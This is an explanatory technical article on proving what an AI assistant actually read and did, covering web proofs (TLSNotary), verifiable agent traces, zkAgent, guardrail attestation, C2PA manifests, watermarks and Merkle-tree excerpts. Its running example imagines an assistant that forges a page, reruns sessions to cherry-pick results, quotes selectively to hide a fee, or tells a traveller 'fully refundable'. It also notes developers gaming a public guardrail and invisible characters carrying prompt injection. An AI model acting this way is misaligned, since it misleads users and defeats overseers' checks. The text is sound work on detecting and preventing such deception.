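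The airline's server signs only the opening exchange of a TLS connection, which proves its identity. After that, each message carries a check value (a MAC) computed from the message and a secret key that the server and the assistant share. A valid check value convinces the assistant that the airline sent the page, because only the two of them have the key and the assistant knows it didn't write the page. An outsider can't tell which of them computed the value, so the assistant could write "less a 4 euro fee" into the page and compute a valid check value for the altered text. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), from an open-source project that develops a remedy, compares a transcript of a TLS connection to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anyone can edit.

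Adding a cryptographic proof afterwards does not help. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a workflow in which an AI agent records its own TLS session, then proves that the handshake was valid and that the response contained certain data. The agent has the session keys throughout, so unless someone else witnesses the session, it could complete a real handshake, encrypt an invented response with the same keys and prove the same things about that response.

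The airline could solve the problem by signing its pages, but few users can make a website do so. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) adds that a website signing its pages could decide which data its users can prove. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to prove that a website sent certain content in an encrypted session, without changing the website. Such evidence is called a web proof, and the technique is also known as zkTLS. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), some designs prevent forgery by splitting the key with a second party, some by sending the traffic through a proxy, and some by keeping the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

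### Splitting the key with a notary

Dan Smidt proposed the idea behind TLSNotary on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013. People who traded bitcoins for bank transfers needed to prove they had paid. According to TLSNotary's history of the project, the first version worked until websites moved to TLS 1.2, which replaced the hash functions that version depended on. Zhang and colleagues then published a design for newer versions of TLS, and TLSNotary's developers rebuilt their software starting in 2022.

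The assistant and a notary together play the part of one ordinary client. TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* describes the procedure, which in outline is as follows:

1. The airline's server has a secret number *k*ₛ and sends the public value *k*ₛ*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The assistant picks a secret *k*ₐ and the notary picks a secret *k*ₙ. The assistant sends the server the sum *k*ₐ*G* + *k*ₙ*G*.
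2. The server multiplies this sum by *k*ₛ to get the shared secret. The assistant computes *k*ₐ(*k*ₛ*G*) and the notary computes *k*ₙ(*k*ₛ*G*). Their results add up to the same secret, but neither of them has it alone.
3. The two turn the secret into TLS keys through secure two-party computation, which lets them calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Each ends up with a share of the keys.
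4. They encrypt the request and decrypt the response jointly. Only the assistant learns the text.
5. The assistant commits to the response, which means that it gives the notary a value that fixes the content without revealing it. The notary signs this value.

The notary keeps its share of the keys secret until the session is over. The assistant can then safely learn the whole key, because the notary already has the airline's encrypted response and the assistant can no longer replace it.

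The notary sees only encrypted data and does not learn which website the assistant visited. The airline sees a normal visitor. The assistant cannot forge the page if the notary is honest, and even a dishonest notary cannot read the page.

This privacy makes requests slower. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a 1 KB request with a 2 KB response took 3.6 seconds on a fibre connection, 10.4 on mobile 5G and 14.5 on cable. On slow connections, most of the time is spent uploading about 30 MB of preparatory data, which takes around 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second but only one second at a gigabit. An assistant in a data centre would be closer to the fast end of this range if its notary also had a fast connection.

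TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, so it could not produce a proof of the airline's page if the airline accepted only TLS 1.3. *TLSNotary*, a roadmap by PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team that develops the software, lists support for TLS 1.3 as paused and plans the first production-ready version for the second half of 2026. Zhang and colleagues' design does extend to TLS 1.3.

### Sending the traffic through a witness

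A notary can also act as a proxy between the assistant and the airline, as TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains. The assistant performs a normal handshake and holds the complete keys. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, which it cannot read and the assistant cannot change.

Afterwards the assistant has to show that its version of the page matches the encrypted copy. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The assistant proves that it derived the session keys from the secret of this handshake, and that those keys correctly decrypt the messages both sides sent to confirm the handshake. The notary then checks that the airline's later messages carry valid check values under the same keys.

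The same encrypted bytes could decrypt to a different page under other keys. *Proxying Is Enough* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a proxy cannot guarantee integrity for every protocol that runs over TLS. According to a summary of the work from IACR (2024), a cryptographers' association, web pages are safe because HTTP messages contain variable-length padding that rules out the attack.

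The proxy design is much faster. The test that took 3.6 to 14.5 seconds with a split key took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds through a proxy. A longer, 51 KB response took 2.6 seconds in an ordinary program and 7.3 seconds in a browser.

The faster method also assumes that nobody can take over the connection between the notary and the airline. Since the assistant has the complete keys, an accomplice on that part of the network could insert a forged page with valid check values. The notary also learns which website the assistant is visiting, and the airline sees the notary's address instead of the assistant's. Many websites block visitors from data centres, so a notary hosted in one may not get the page.

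### Fetching the page inside a TEE

A program in a TEE can fetch the page and sign what it receives. The program holds the TLS keys, so the assistant's operator cannot use them. The user checks which program was running, as with the sealed routers that forward requests to AI models.

Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, recently moved its payment checks from a proxy to a TEE on Amazon's cloud, which cut the time per check from about 30 seconds to less than one. TLSNotary, which admits it is not neutral because it develops the rival method, agrees in *Where does your trust live?* (2026) that the move made false confirmations harder. Before, anyone who controlled Peer's signing key could confirm a payment that never happened. Now an attacker would have to compromise Amazon's keys or the isolation of its hardware.

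The TEE gives the user less privacy than the proxy. With the proxy, the user's login reached only the bank or payment service it belonged to, whereas the program inside the TEE receives the login and reads the full response. This hardly matters for an airline's public refund terms, but it matters more if the assistant has to log in to the traveller's loyalty account.

As with a sealed router, outsiders would need to review and rebuild the program, but TLSNotary notes that Peer had not yet published the code. The hardware is another weak point. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one known attack costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes for someone with physical access to the machine, so the protection depends on the data centre's physical security.

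| | Split key | Proxy | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who an outsider must trust | Notary | Notary, and the network between it and the website | Hardware or cloud company, and whoever reviewed the program |
| What allows a forged page | Notary colludes with the assistant | The same, or an accomplice takes over the network connection | A stolen hardware key or a flawed program |
| What the witness learns | Size and timing of encrypted data | The same, plus the website's identity | The program sees everything, including logins |
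| Time for a short response | 3.6 to 15.5 seconds | 1 to 2 seconds | Under 1 second at Peer |

A system can combine them by running the notary inside a TEE. The notary still sees only encrypted data, and its operator can't easily sign a session that never took place.

### Somebody still has to trust the notary

Anyone other than the notary who checks a web proof has to trust the notary, whereas some proofs on blockchains can be verified without trusting anybody. In June 2026, TLSNotary corrected the common belief that web proofs work the same way. A notary and an assistant can forge any page they like if they pool their shares of the key. An honest notary knows it hasn't done this, so it has good reason to believe the session is authentic. Everyone else has only the notary's signed statement that it witnessed the session, and they all rely on the same notary no matter how many of them check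 the signature.

Mathematics guarantees that the text the assistant reveals matches what the notary witnessed, and that the hidden text stays hidden. But it can't guarantee to an outsider that a real session took place.

The traveller could avoid trusting a notary by taking its place. In the split-key design, their phone would have to receive most of the 30 MB of preparatory data for each page, so the proxy design is more practical. The assistant would connect to the airline through the phone, and the airline would be less likely to block the connection because it would see an ordinary mobile address. But the proof would carry little weight in a dispute with the airline, which couldn't rule out that the traveller and the assistant had invented the page together.

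For disputes, it is better to use several independent notaries and accept the page only if enough of them sign. If a cheat has an independent 5% chance of corrupting each notary, the chance of corrupting at least three out of five is about 0.1%. But each notary has to witness its own session, so five notaries take five times the work, and the method works badly for a price that changes between visits. The TLSNotary project considers it impractical for now to split the notary's role in a single session among several parties. Some projects require notaries to deposit money that they lose if they cheat, so users rely on the deposit being larger than what a notary could gain by cheating, rather than on the notary's honesty.

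### A web proof of the refund terms

An independent notary makes the traveller's dispute easier to settle. When the assistant opens the airline's terms, the notary signs a commitment to the page. The assistant can later prove that a server with a valid certificate for the airline's domain sent the words "less a 40 euro fee". It can't produce the same proof for a version without the fee unless the airline sent one.

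The web proof shows that the page the assistant received came from the website and wasn't altered. It doesn't cover the assistant's answer, so it would be the same whether the assistant told the traveller about the fee or answered "fully refundable". It also doesn't rule out cloaking, in which a website shows different pages to different visitors, so the traveller might have received a different page.

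A traveller can also use a web proof as evidence against a website. Zhang and colleagues built an application that lets shoppers prove claims of price discrimination. A traveller who suspected the airline of charging them more than other people could prove the price it offered them without disclosing the rest of their account page.

**Revealing part of a page.** Web proofs let the assistant hide some of the text, which is useful for account numbers but dangerous for refund terms. The assistant could reveal "refundable until 24 hours before departure" and hide the fee. It could also reveal "cancellation fee: 0 euros" from the row for flexible tickets and present it as the rule for a basic one. Zhang and colleagues guard against this second trick by requiring the assistant to prove that the text comes from the right place in the page's structure, such as the entry for basic fares. They call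 this protection context integrity. To save time, their method reduces the page to a shorter form and analyses only that.

Context integrity would catch the fee taken from the wrong row, but not an exception that the assistant hid elsewhere on the page. For public terms, it makes more sense to demand the whole page and let the assistant hide only secrets such as its login. This can also be faster, because if the assistant doesn't need to hide any of the response, it can give the notary the decryption key instead of proving the text in zero knowledge. The length of the page then adds almost nothing to the time.

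An assistant can open the same page many times and present only the result it likes, and the proof of that result will still be genuine. If an airline shows one visitor in ten a promotional page with no fee, an assistant that opens 20 sessions has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing that page at least once.

The user could reduce this risk by choosing the notary, sending it a nonce for each question, and having it witness only one session per nonce. The assistant would then have only one session to present, and the nonce would also prevent it from presenting last month's proof. This helps only when the website's responses vary randomly. An assistant that had already learned, on visits without a notary, that the airline charges less in one country could make its one witnessed visit from there.

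### Recording an agent's whole run

A series of web proofs can show what the assistant did after it received a page, which a proof for that page alone can't. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that run on a company's server and call a language model over the internet. The company can change the model's input, alter its output or write the output itself. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

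VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces. It treats an agent as a model plus a set of tools it is allowed to use. A run of the agent produces a trace

*τ* = ((*y*⁰, *T*⁰), (*y*¹, *T*¹), …, (*y*ⁿ, *T*ⁿ)),

where *y*ʲ is the model's text at step *j*, and *T*ʲ lists the tools it called at that step, with the input and the result of each call. An output counts as authentic if it appears in a valid trace of that agent.

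The developer publishes an Agent Identity Document that lists the model, the tools, the hashes of the programs that write requests and read responses, and the method for verifying each part, such as a notary's public key. A user then checks every call in the trace. The notary's signature must be valid, the published programs must produce the recorded request from the previous steps, and the output must match the recorded response. The trace is only as reliable as the weakest verification method.

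In the fare example, the trace would show that the model requested the airline's terms, that the result contained the 40 euro clause, that the next request to the model included the clause, and that the model's output was "fully refundable". VET would not prevent the omission, but an auditor could see that it was made by the model and not the page reader.

Grigor and colleagues measured the time for a short exchange with five models. The table gives seconds per message.

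| Model | Direct call | Through a TEE proxy | With a notary, 1st message | With a notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The reported figure for web proofs, typically less than three times as long as a direct call, is right for the start of a conversation. By the 32nd message, four of the five models exceeded it, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so the amount of text to notarise keeps growing. The notary added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to the 32nd message whichever model was answering, because the added time depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Summarising the older messages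 would keep that time down.

Grigor and colleagues achieved these times by opening a new connection for every message and preparing it while the model is still answering the previous one, which cuts the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds. A single connection for the whole conversation took 9.8 seconds to set up for six messages and could not handle many more. Putting the notary in a TEE made a conversation of 32 messages about 12% slower.

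They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to try the system on a realistic task. It fetches cryptocurrency prices and prediction market odds through a TEE proxy, which is good enough for public data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides what to trade. The calls to Claude contain a secret access key and possibly private instructions, so VeriTrade uses web proofs for them. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the calls to Claude also went through a TEE proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds is unimportant for an agent that trades periodically.

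VET has two large gaps. The operator can still run the agent repeatedly and publish only the trace it prefers, and Grigor and colleagues do not claim to prevent this. They also assume that the company behind the model behaves correctly. That assumption is reasonable when a small travel service uses Claude through Anthropic's interface, but travellers get much less protection when the same company runs both the agent and the model it calls.

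### Proving the model's computation

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the model provider is honest. A provider could run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or invent the results of a web search run on its own servers. The system produces one cryptographic proof for a complete run. This proof covers the model's calculations from the input text to the output and ties each tool result to separate evidence, such as a web proof.

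Earlier systems proved the computation again for every token the model produced. Wang and colleagues instead check every token with a single pass of the model over the complete text. This works because each token depends only on the ones before it, which are all known once the run has finished.

For a 512-token text, the proof took 0.40 seconds per token, or almost three and a half minutes in total. This is 767 times faster than the previous best system. Verification took 0.42 seconds, down from more than an hour. A run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to verify.

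The 512-token test used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that another recent system takes 150 seconds per token to produce a proof for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. Proving a whole text at once may also reduce the time for larger models, but for now such proofs are too slow for everyday questions to a leading assistant.

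If a tool result comes from a website, zkAgent relies on a web proof, which requires trusting the witness to that session. The rest of the proof shows only that the advertised model produced the answer, which could still wrongly say "fully refundable".

### Proving that a safety check ran

A developer might promise that its assistant compares every answer with the source before showing it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to verify such a promise. The developer runs the agent inside a TEE with an open-source check, or guardrail, that all of the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through. For each answer, the hardware signs a hash of the checking program and a hash of the question and answer. The agent's instructions can remain secret.

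Answers took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The signature added about 0.1 seconds more, and a user can verify it in 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but still only $0.19.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. One of the checks they ran, Loki, searches the web for evidence about each claim in an answer. It flagged 81% of the false claims in their test, but 29% of its flags were mistaken. The content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages. Because the check is public, a dishonest developer can also test misleading answers against it until one passes.

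A signed statement that a citation checker ran would be about as useful to the traveller as the checker itself. It would still stop a company from advertising a check that it had switched off to save money.

### The source-integrity gap

Agents also report facts to one another. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that must convince a risk agent that a client's order is below a limit. At present, the trading agent either sends the amount, which reveals more than necessary, or just asserts that the order complies. Gopalakrishna's system lets it prove that the order is below the limit without revealing the amount. The proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1 millisecond to verify, and it is valid only for the request that prompted it.

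The trading agent first commits to a number *v* and then proves that *v* is below the limit. The proof does not show where *v* came from. If the order is for 90,000 euros and the agent commits to 9,000, it can still produce a valid proof that 9,000 is below a limit of 50,000. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and regards it, rather than speed, as the main limitation of such proofs.

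The gap would appear in the fare example if a booking agent proved to the traveller's assistant that "the cancellation fee is at most 50 euros". The booking agent could commit to any number up to 50 and the proof would be valid, even if the airline's page gave the fee as 150. A web proof could fill the gap by tying the committed number to the page the airline sent.

Gopalakrishna's own construction ties the proof to a TEE's signed statement, so that the recipient can check which program read the number from the original record. The statement also links back to the proof, to prevent anyone from pairing the statement with a different proof. So far the construction has worked only with a simulated authority instead of a hardware maker's. It also still depends on the program reading the right record.

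Gopalakrishna prefers, where possible, to run the proving software beside the original data and have the source sign the committed value. The booking agent could not then substitute a number, and the traveller would not need a notary. But this would require the airline's cooperation, which web proofs were designed to do without.

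## Signed content and C2PA

Users need web proofs only because most websites do not sign their pages. If a newspaper or an airline signed its text, anyone could check the text later, however it reached them. The best-developed system for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It attaches a manifest, a signed record of a file's origin and edits, to the file. So far companies have used manifests mainly for images, video and sound. Manifests work less well for text.

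### How a manifest works

The parts of a manifest have fixed names in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification. To sign an article *d*, a newspaper's software takes four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the article, such as who published it and which program edited it. One assertion contains the hash H(*d*).
2. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each.
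3. It signs the claim with the newspaper's private key and adds the newspaper's certificate.
4. It can also send the signature to a timestamp authority, a service that signs the current time together with a hash of what it receives.

If someone then changes a word of the article, H(*d*) no longer matches the assertion. If they update the assertion to match, its hash no longer matches the claim. If they also update the claim, the signature no longer verifies.

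A program that checks manifests is called a validator. Under C2PA, it first checks the signature, then the timestamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then compares the assertions and the article with their hashes.

The validator also needs to know whose key made the signature. It accepts certificates from issuers on a trust list, much as a browser accepts certain certificate authorities. For news, the standards body IPTC keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified. According to IPTC, the list includes the broadcasters Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions and RTÉ and the news agencies AFP and NTB. IPTC's *Media Provenance* states that the list covers only a publisher's identity and not the truth of its content.

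The hash of the article's exact bytes is a hard binding. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, by Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), explains the main drawback of hard bindings for images, which is that saving a picture in another format breaks the binding even if the picture looks the same. C2PA therefore also allows soft bindings, which use a hidden watermark or a fingerprint that stays similar when the content changes slightly. They survive more editing, but an attacker can sometimes craft different content with a matching fingerprint.

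For text, tolerance of small changes is a more basic problem. A fingerprint that tolerates a change of one word in a thousand could match an article to a copy missing the "not" in "this does not apply to Light fares". A soft binding can help an assistant find a text's original, but showing that the text is unaltered requires a hard binding.

A manifest can also list ingredients, which are the works used to make the current one. If a newspaper builds a graphic around an agency's photograph, the graphic's manifest can refer to the photograph's manifest, and a validator can check both. In principle, the manifest for an assistant's summary could list the original article as an ingredient.

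### Putting a manifest into text

An image file has room for data that viewers never see, whereas plain text consists only of characters. C2PA's guidance for developers suggests storing the manifest separately when a format has no room for it, but the two can then easily lose each other. Version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, has three ways to keep them together, which PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes:

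- On a web page, the manifest goes into a script element in the page's code, or the code links to it.
- In structured text, such as Markdown or a program's source code, it goes into a comment or the block of settings at the top, between two marker lines.
- In plain text, it becomes a string of invisible characters.

The last method uses 256 invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of the character before them, such as a plain and a coloured emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the software can replace each byte of the manifest with one selector. Most selectors take four bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text, so a 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters and almost 20,000 bytes to the article.

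The manifest can be copied along with the text when someone copies and pastes it. But if a reader copies only one paragraph, the manifest is either left out or included with a hash of the whole article, which won't match the paragraph's hash.

In January 2026, Constable and Hadley, who help maintain Unicode, objected to the Unicode Consortium's technical committee that the method uses valid characters in a way the standard does not permit (*Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, 2026). A variation selector is supposed to follow a character whose appearance it can change, and the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* does not allow users to invent their own combinations. The committee discussed how fragile and how secure the method was and, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026), recommended a formal liaison with C2PA.

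In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) went further in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposing that software display each misplaced selector as a missing character, which usually appears as an empty box. They argued that invisible characters can hide information from readers and be used for prompt injection, in which hidden text gives instructions to an AI model. Under this rule, the article with the 5,000-byte manifest would show thousands of boxes.

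In April the committee adopted a revised version for Unicode 18.0, with formal definitions and new guidance on the abuse of invisible characters. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), Davis wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible, but earlier drafts with stronger wording had raised many difficult cases and failed to win consensus. Condrey's *Content Binding* (2026), a draft for internet engineers, rejects invisible characters altogether because software can't distinguish them from an attack by their structure. Condrey prefers blocks with visible markers, a format that signed email has used for decades.

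The security objection is especially serious for AI assistants, because a careful page reader should delete stray invisible characters before passing text to a model, and that would also delete the manifest. The page reader could check the manifest first and delete it afterwards, but older software without C2PA support would delete it unchecked. The web page method avoids this conflict, so it is better for a newspaper or an airline that wants assistants to verify its pages.

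Constable and Hadley suspect that European law partly explains the hurry. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-detectable marks on the text, images and sound their AI systems generate. IPTC's *industry news* reports that the European AI Office released a code of practice in June 2026 with guidance on adding these marks as metadata. The requirement covers an assistant's output but does not require newspapers to sign their articles.

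### Weaknesses in C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) is an independent security analysis of C2PA. The researchers identify two security claims in the specification, that validators should detect any tampering with a manifest and that they should detect changes to the file outside certain excluded parts. They add three goals they consider essential: the signer and the validator should agree on the time of signing, validators should agree with one another, and the protection should cover the whole file. They found that C2PA meets none of the five. The cryptography is well tested, and the faults come from how the specification uses it.

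The most serious fault concerns stolen or misused keys. The issuer can revoke the affected signer's certificate, but C2PA does not require validators to check for revocation, because asking an issuer about a certificate discloses whose content the user is viewing. The specification permits only this kind of query and forbids downloading a list of all revoked certificates, although Golaszewski and colleagues point out that the list would protect privacy better.

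Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither told the user about the revocation. If someone stole a newspaper's key, an assistant that relied on a validator like Adobe's could present a forged article as authentic long after the newspaper had reported the theft.

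Timestamps can also be manipulated. In the full study, Golaszewski and colleagues used formal methods, which analyse a protocol mathematically, to show that the signer and the validator can end up with different timestamps. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without causing validation to fail. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement will normally make a document look newer than it is. This might confuse the order of events when the document is a news photograph, or could make last year's rules look current when it is an airline's refund terms. The researchers suggest putting a timestamp inside the signed data.

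The excluded parts of a file let people remove private details, such as a location, after signing. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS position in an excluded part. Researchers changed the position in a signed photograph, and a validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without a warning. A manifest inside a text also needs an exclusion, because a hash cannot cover the characters that contain it. Assistants should treat anything in an excluded part as unsigned.

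Signatures can also fail validation as they age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature could fail while officials must still keep the record. A timestamp would normally help by showing that the publisher signed before the certificate expired, which is another reason to protect timestamps from removal.

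C2PA runs a conformance programme that certifies products. According to Kaptur's *Content Provenance Grows Up* (2026), validators now trust signatures only from certified products, which must meet strict requirements for handling keys. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports, does not examine source code, and sets no security requirements for validators. Both descriptions can be accurate, but strict requirements do little if nobody tests whether products meet them.

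Google and C2PA have adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA released in January 2026. The researchers say version 2.4 addresses none of the remaining ones. An assistant's developer can already check for revocation on every page, ignore excluded data, and record when the assistant fetched the page instead of relying on the manifest's timestamp.

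### What watermarks can establish

A manifest is easy to remove, so some companies also add watermarks. In an image, a watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that people don't notice. In text from a language model, it is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which a detector can find if the text is long enough.

The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) compares manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Microsoft helped found C2PA, but the report plainly states the limits of all three. The last column of the table applies the report's findings to text.

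| Method | What a positive result shows | Main difficulty with text |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | A particular signer vouched for this exact content | Many text formats have no place for it |
| Watermark | The content probably came from a system that adds this watermark | Paraphrasing can remove it, and short passages give unreliable results |
| Fingerprint | The content resembles an item in a database | Similar wording can have a different meaning |

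Young and colleagues recommend combining a manifest with a watermark that holds an identification number. If someone strips the manifest from an image, a validator can use the number to retrieve it from a database. Under certain conditions this gives what they call high-confidence validation, and they advise companies to show the public only such results. Weaker signals could mislead people, partly because of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look artificial or vice versa. Young and colleagues do not consider fingerprints reliable enough for this purpose, though investigators can still use them manually.

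The combination works much less well for an assistant that reads text, because the assistant paraphrases, and paraphrasing removes a text watermark. If the provider watermarks the assistant's answer, the traveller can learn from the watermark that an AI wrote it, which they already knew, but not whether the answer matches the airline's page.

An image's C2PA manifest and its watermark can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues attached valid manifests describing only human editing to images watermarked as AI-generated, and both signals passed when checked separately. The researchers didn't have to break any cryptography, because C2PA does not require signers to declare that an image came from AI. When they checked both signals together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly. However, they used only one type of watermark and made the manifests themselves, so the perfect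 score may not carry over to images from the wider internet.

A manifest without this declaration resembles an unbalanced summary, because every statement in it can be accurate while the most important fact is missing. A signature protects the statements the signer chose to make but cannot reveal what the signer left out.

### A signed article passes through an assistant

Suppose a newspaper publishes an eight-paragraph article about the airline and signs it with a manifest in the page's code. Paragraph 3 reads, "The airline refunds tickets that passengers cancel at least 24 hours before departure." Paragraph 4 reads, "Light fares are excluded." The traveller, who has a Light fare, asks the assistant what the newspaper reported.

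When the assistant's page reader downloads the page, it can verify the certificate, the signature and the hash of the article. It then usually converts the page to plain text for the model, which removes the manifest and changes the bytes. To prove anything later, the assistant has to keep the original page. A hash of the whole page would stop matching whenever an advert changed, so it would be better for the newspaper to sign only the text of the article.

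The signature still verifies if the assistant copies the entire article without changing a character. Even replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones would change the hash and make verification fail. Ordinary code should therefore copy the article and deliver the manifest with it.

If the assistant quotes only paragraph 3, the hash won't match, because the newspaper signed the whole article. The assistant can send the full article in the background so that the traveller's software can verify it and check that the paragraph appears in it. This is simple and works with today's manifests, but it requires permission to pass on the full text, which the assistant may not have if, for instance, the article is behind a paywall.

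A translation cannot be checked byte for byte against the original. The newspaper could publish and sign its own German version, which could be verified like any other article. If the assistant translates the article instead, the newspaper's signature shows only that an English original exists, and someone who reads both languages has to judge the translation.

A summary escapes the signature for the same reason, since it is a new text whose accuracy depends on meaning.

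| What the assistant does | Does the newspaper's signature still verify? | What the traveller can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the page | Yes, until the page reader converts it | Nothing directly, unless the assistant passes on the original |
| Copies the article | Yes, if every character is the same | The newspaper signed this text |
| Quotes a paragraph | Only with the full article or a special proof | The paragraph comes from the article |
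| Translates it | No | Who made the translation, if the translator signs it |
| Summarises it | No | Who issued the summary, if the provider signs it |

One measure of this loss is durability, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that a validator can still recover a signal after the changes that content typically undergoes on its way to the viewer. The paper applies this measure to images and video, where the changes are mostly cropping and compression. For text, durability depends almost entirely on the assistant's design. The newspaper's signature has a durability close to 1 if the assistant always delivers the original with its answer, but even a cryptographically strong signature has a durability of 0 if the assistant shows only summaries.

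### Proving where one paragraph came from

A Merkle tree lets the assistant prove the origin of a paragraph without sending the rest of the article. The newspaper first computes a hash for each paragraph,

*h*ᵢ = H(*i*, *r*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ),

where *i* is the paragraph's number, *p*ᵢ is its text and *r*ᵢ is a random value. It then hashes the results in pairs. The hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ give *h*₁₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ give *h*₃₄, and so on. The four new hashes form two pairs, which give *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and these give a single final hash called the root. The newspaper signs only the root.

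To release paragraph 3, the assistant sends its text, its random value, the signed root and three other hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The traveller's software then does the following:

1. It computes *h*₃ from the paragraph.
2. It combines *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
3. It combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄.
4. It combines *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the signed root.

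If they match, the newspaper published exactly these words as the third paragraph of this article. With SHA-256, the three hashes take up only 96 bytes. The number of hashes grows slowly with the document's length, so a document with 1,024 paragraphs would need ten, or 320 bytes.

The random values protect the paragraphs that the assistant does not release. Without them, someone could guess the text of a short paragraph, hash the guess and see whether it matched *h*₄. This protection is unimportant for a public article but matters for a medical record or a private contract.

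The proof does not show whether paragraph 4 qualifies paragraph 3. The traveller receives genuine words with a valid signature but is still misled, because the sentence about Light fares is in paragraph 4, which the proof includes only as the hash *h*₄. A stronger signature or a longer hash would not help, since every part of the proof is already correct.

The tree does make it easier to look for the omission. The hash *h*₄ fixes the wording of paragraph 4, so if the traveller asks for that paragraph, the assistant can refuse to supply it but can't invent a harmless replacement. The traveller's software could automatically request the paragraphs on either side of every quotation. If the newspaper also signed the total number of paragraphs, the software could show how many the assistant had withheld. Checking the neighbouring paragraphs would still miss the exception if it were in paragraph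 7.

A redactable signature stays valid when someone removes parts of the document, and the tree with random values is a simple version of one. The signer can limit what others may remove. For example, if the newspaper hashes paragraphs 3 and 4 as one unit, nobody can prove the origin of the refund rule without also releasing the exception.

This idea suits the airline's own terms especially well because the airline knows which conditions belong together. It could put the 24-hour rule, the 40 euro fee and the exclusion of Light fares into one unit, so that every verified excerpt of the rule would contain its conditions. This would prevent some failures of balance caused by quoting too little. But it relies on the airline to group its terms fairly, and a company that prefers customers to overlook a fee has a reason not to. An assistant could also display the complete unit and still write "fully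 refundable" above it.

### An assistant that signs its summary

The assistant's provider could attach its own manifest to the summary and list the newspaper's article as an ingredient. The traveller's software would then check two signatures. The newspaper's would show that the article is authentic, and the provider's would show that the provider issued the summary and named that article as its source.

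Both signatures would verify whether the summary contained "Light fares are excluded from refunds" or "all tickets are fully refundable". The list of ingredients is also the provider's own statement, so it could include an article the model never opened or omit a travel blog from which the model took the false claim. A valid manifest therefore identifies someone the traveller can hold accountable, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary is accurate.

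Accountability still has practical value. The provider could not later deny what its assistant wrote, and a misquoted newspaper would have evidence. Each signed summary would also identify the exact version of the article for auditors to compare it with.

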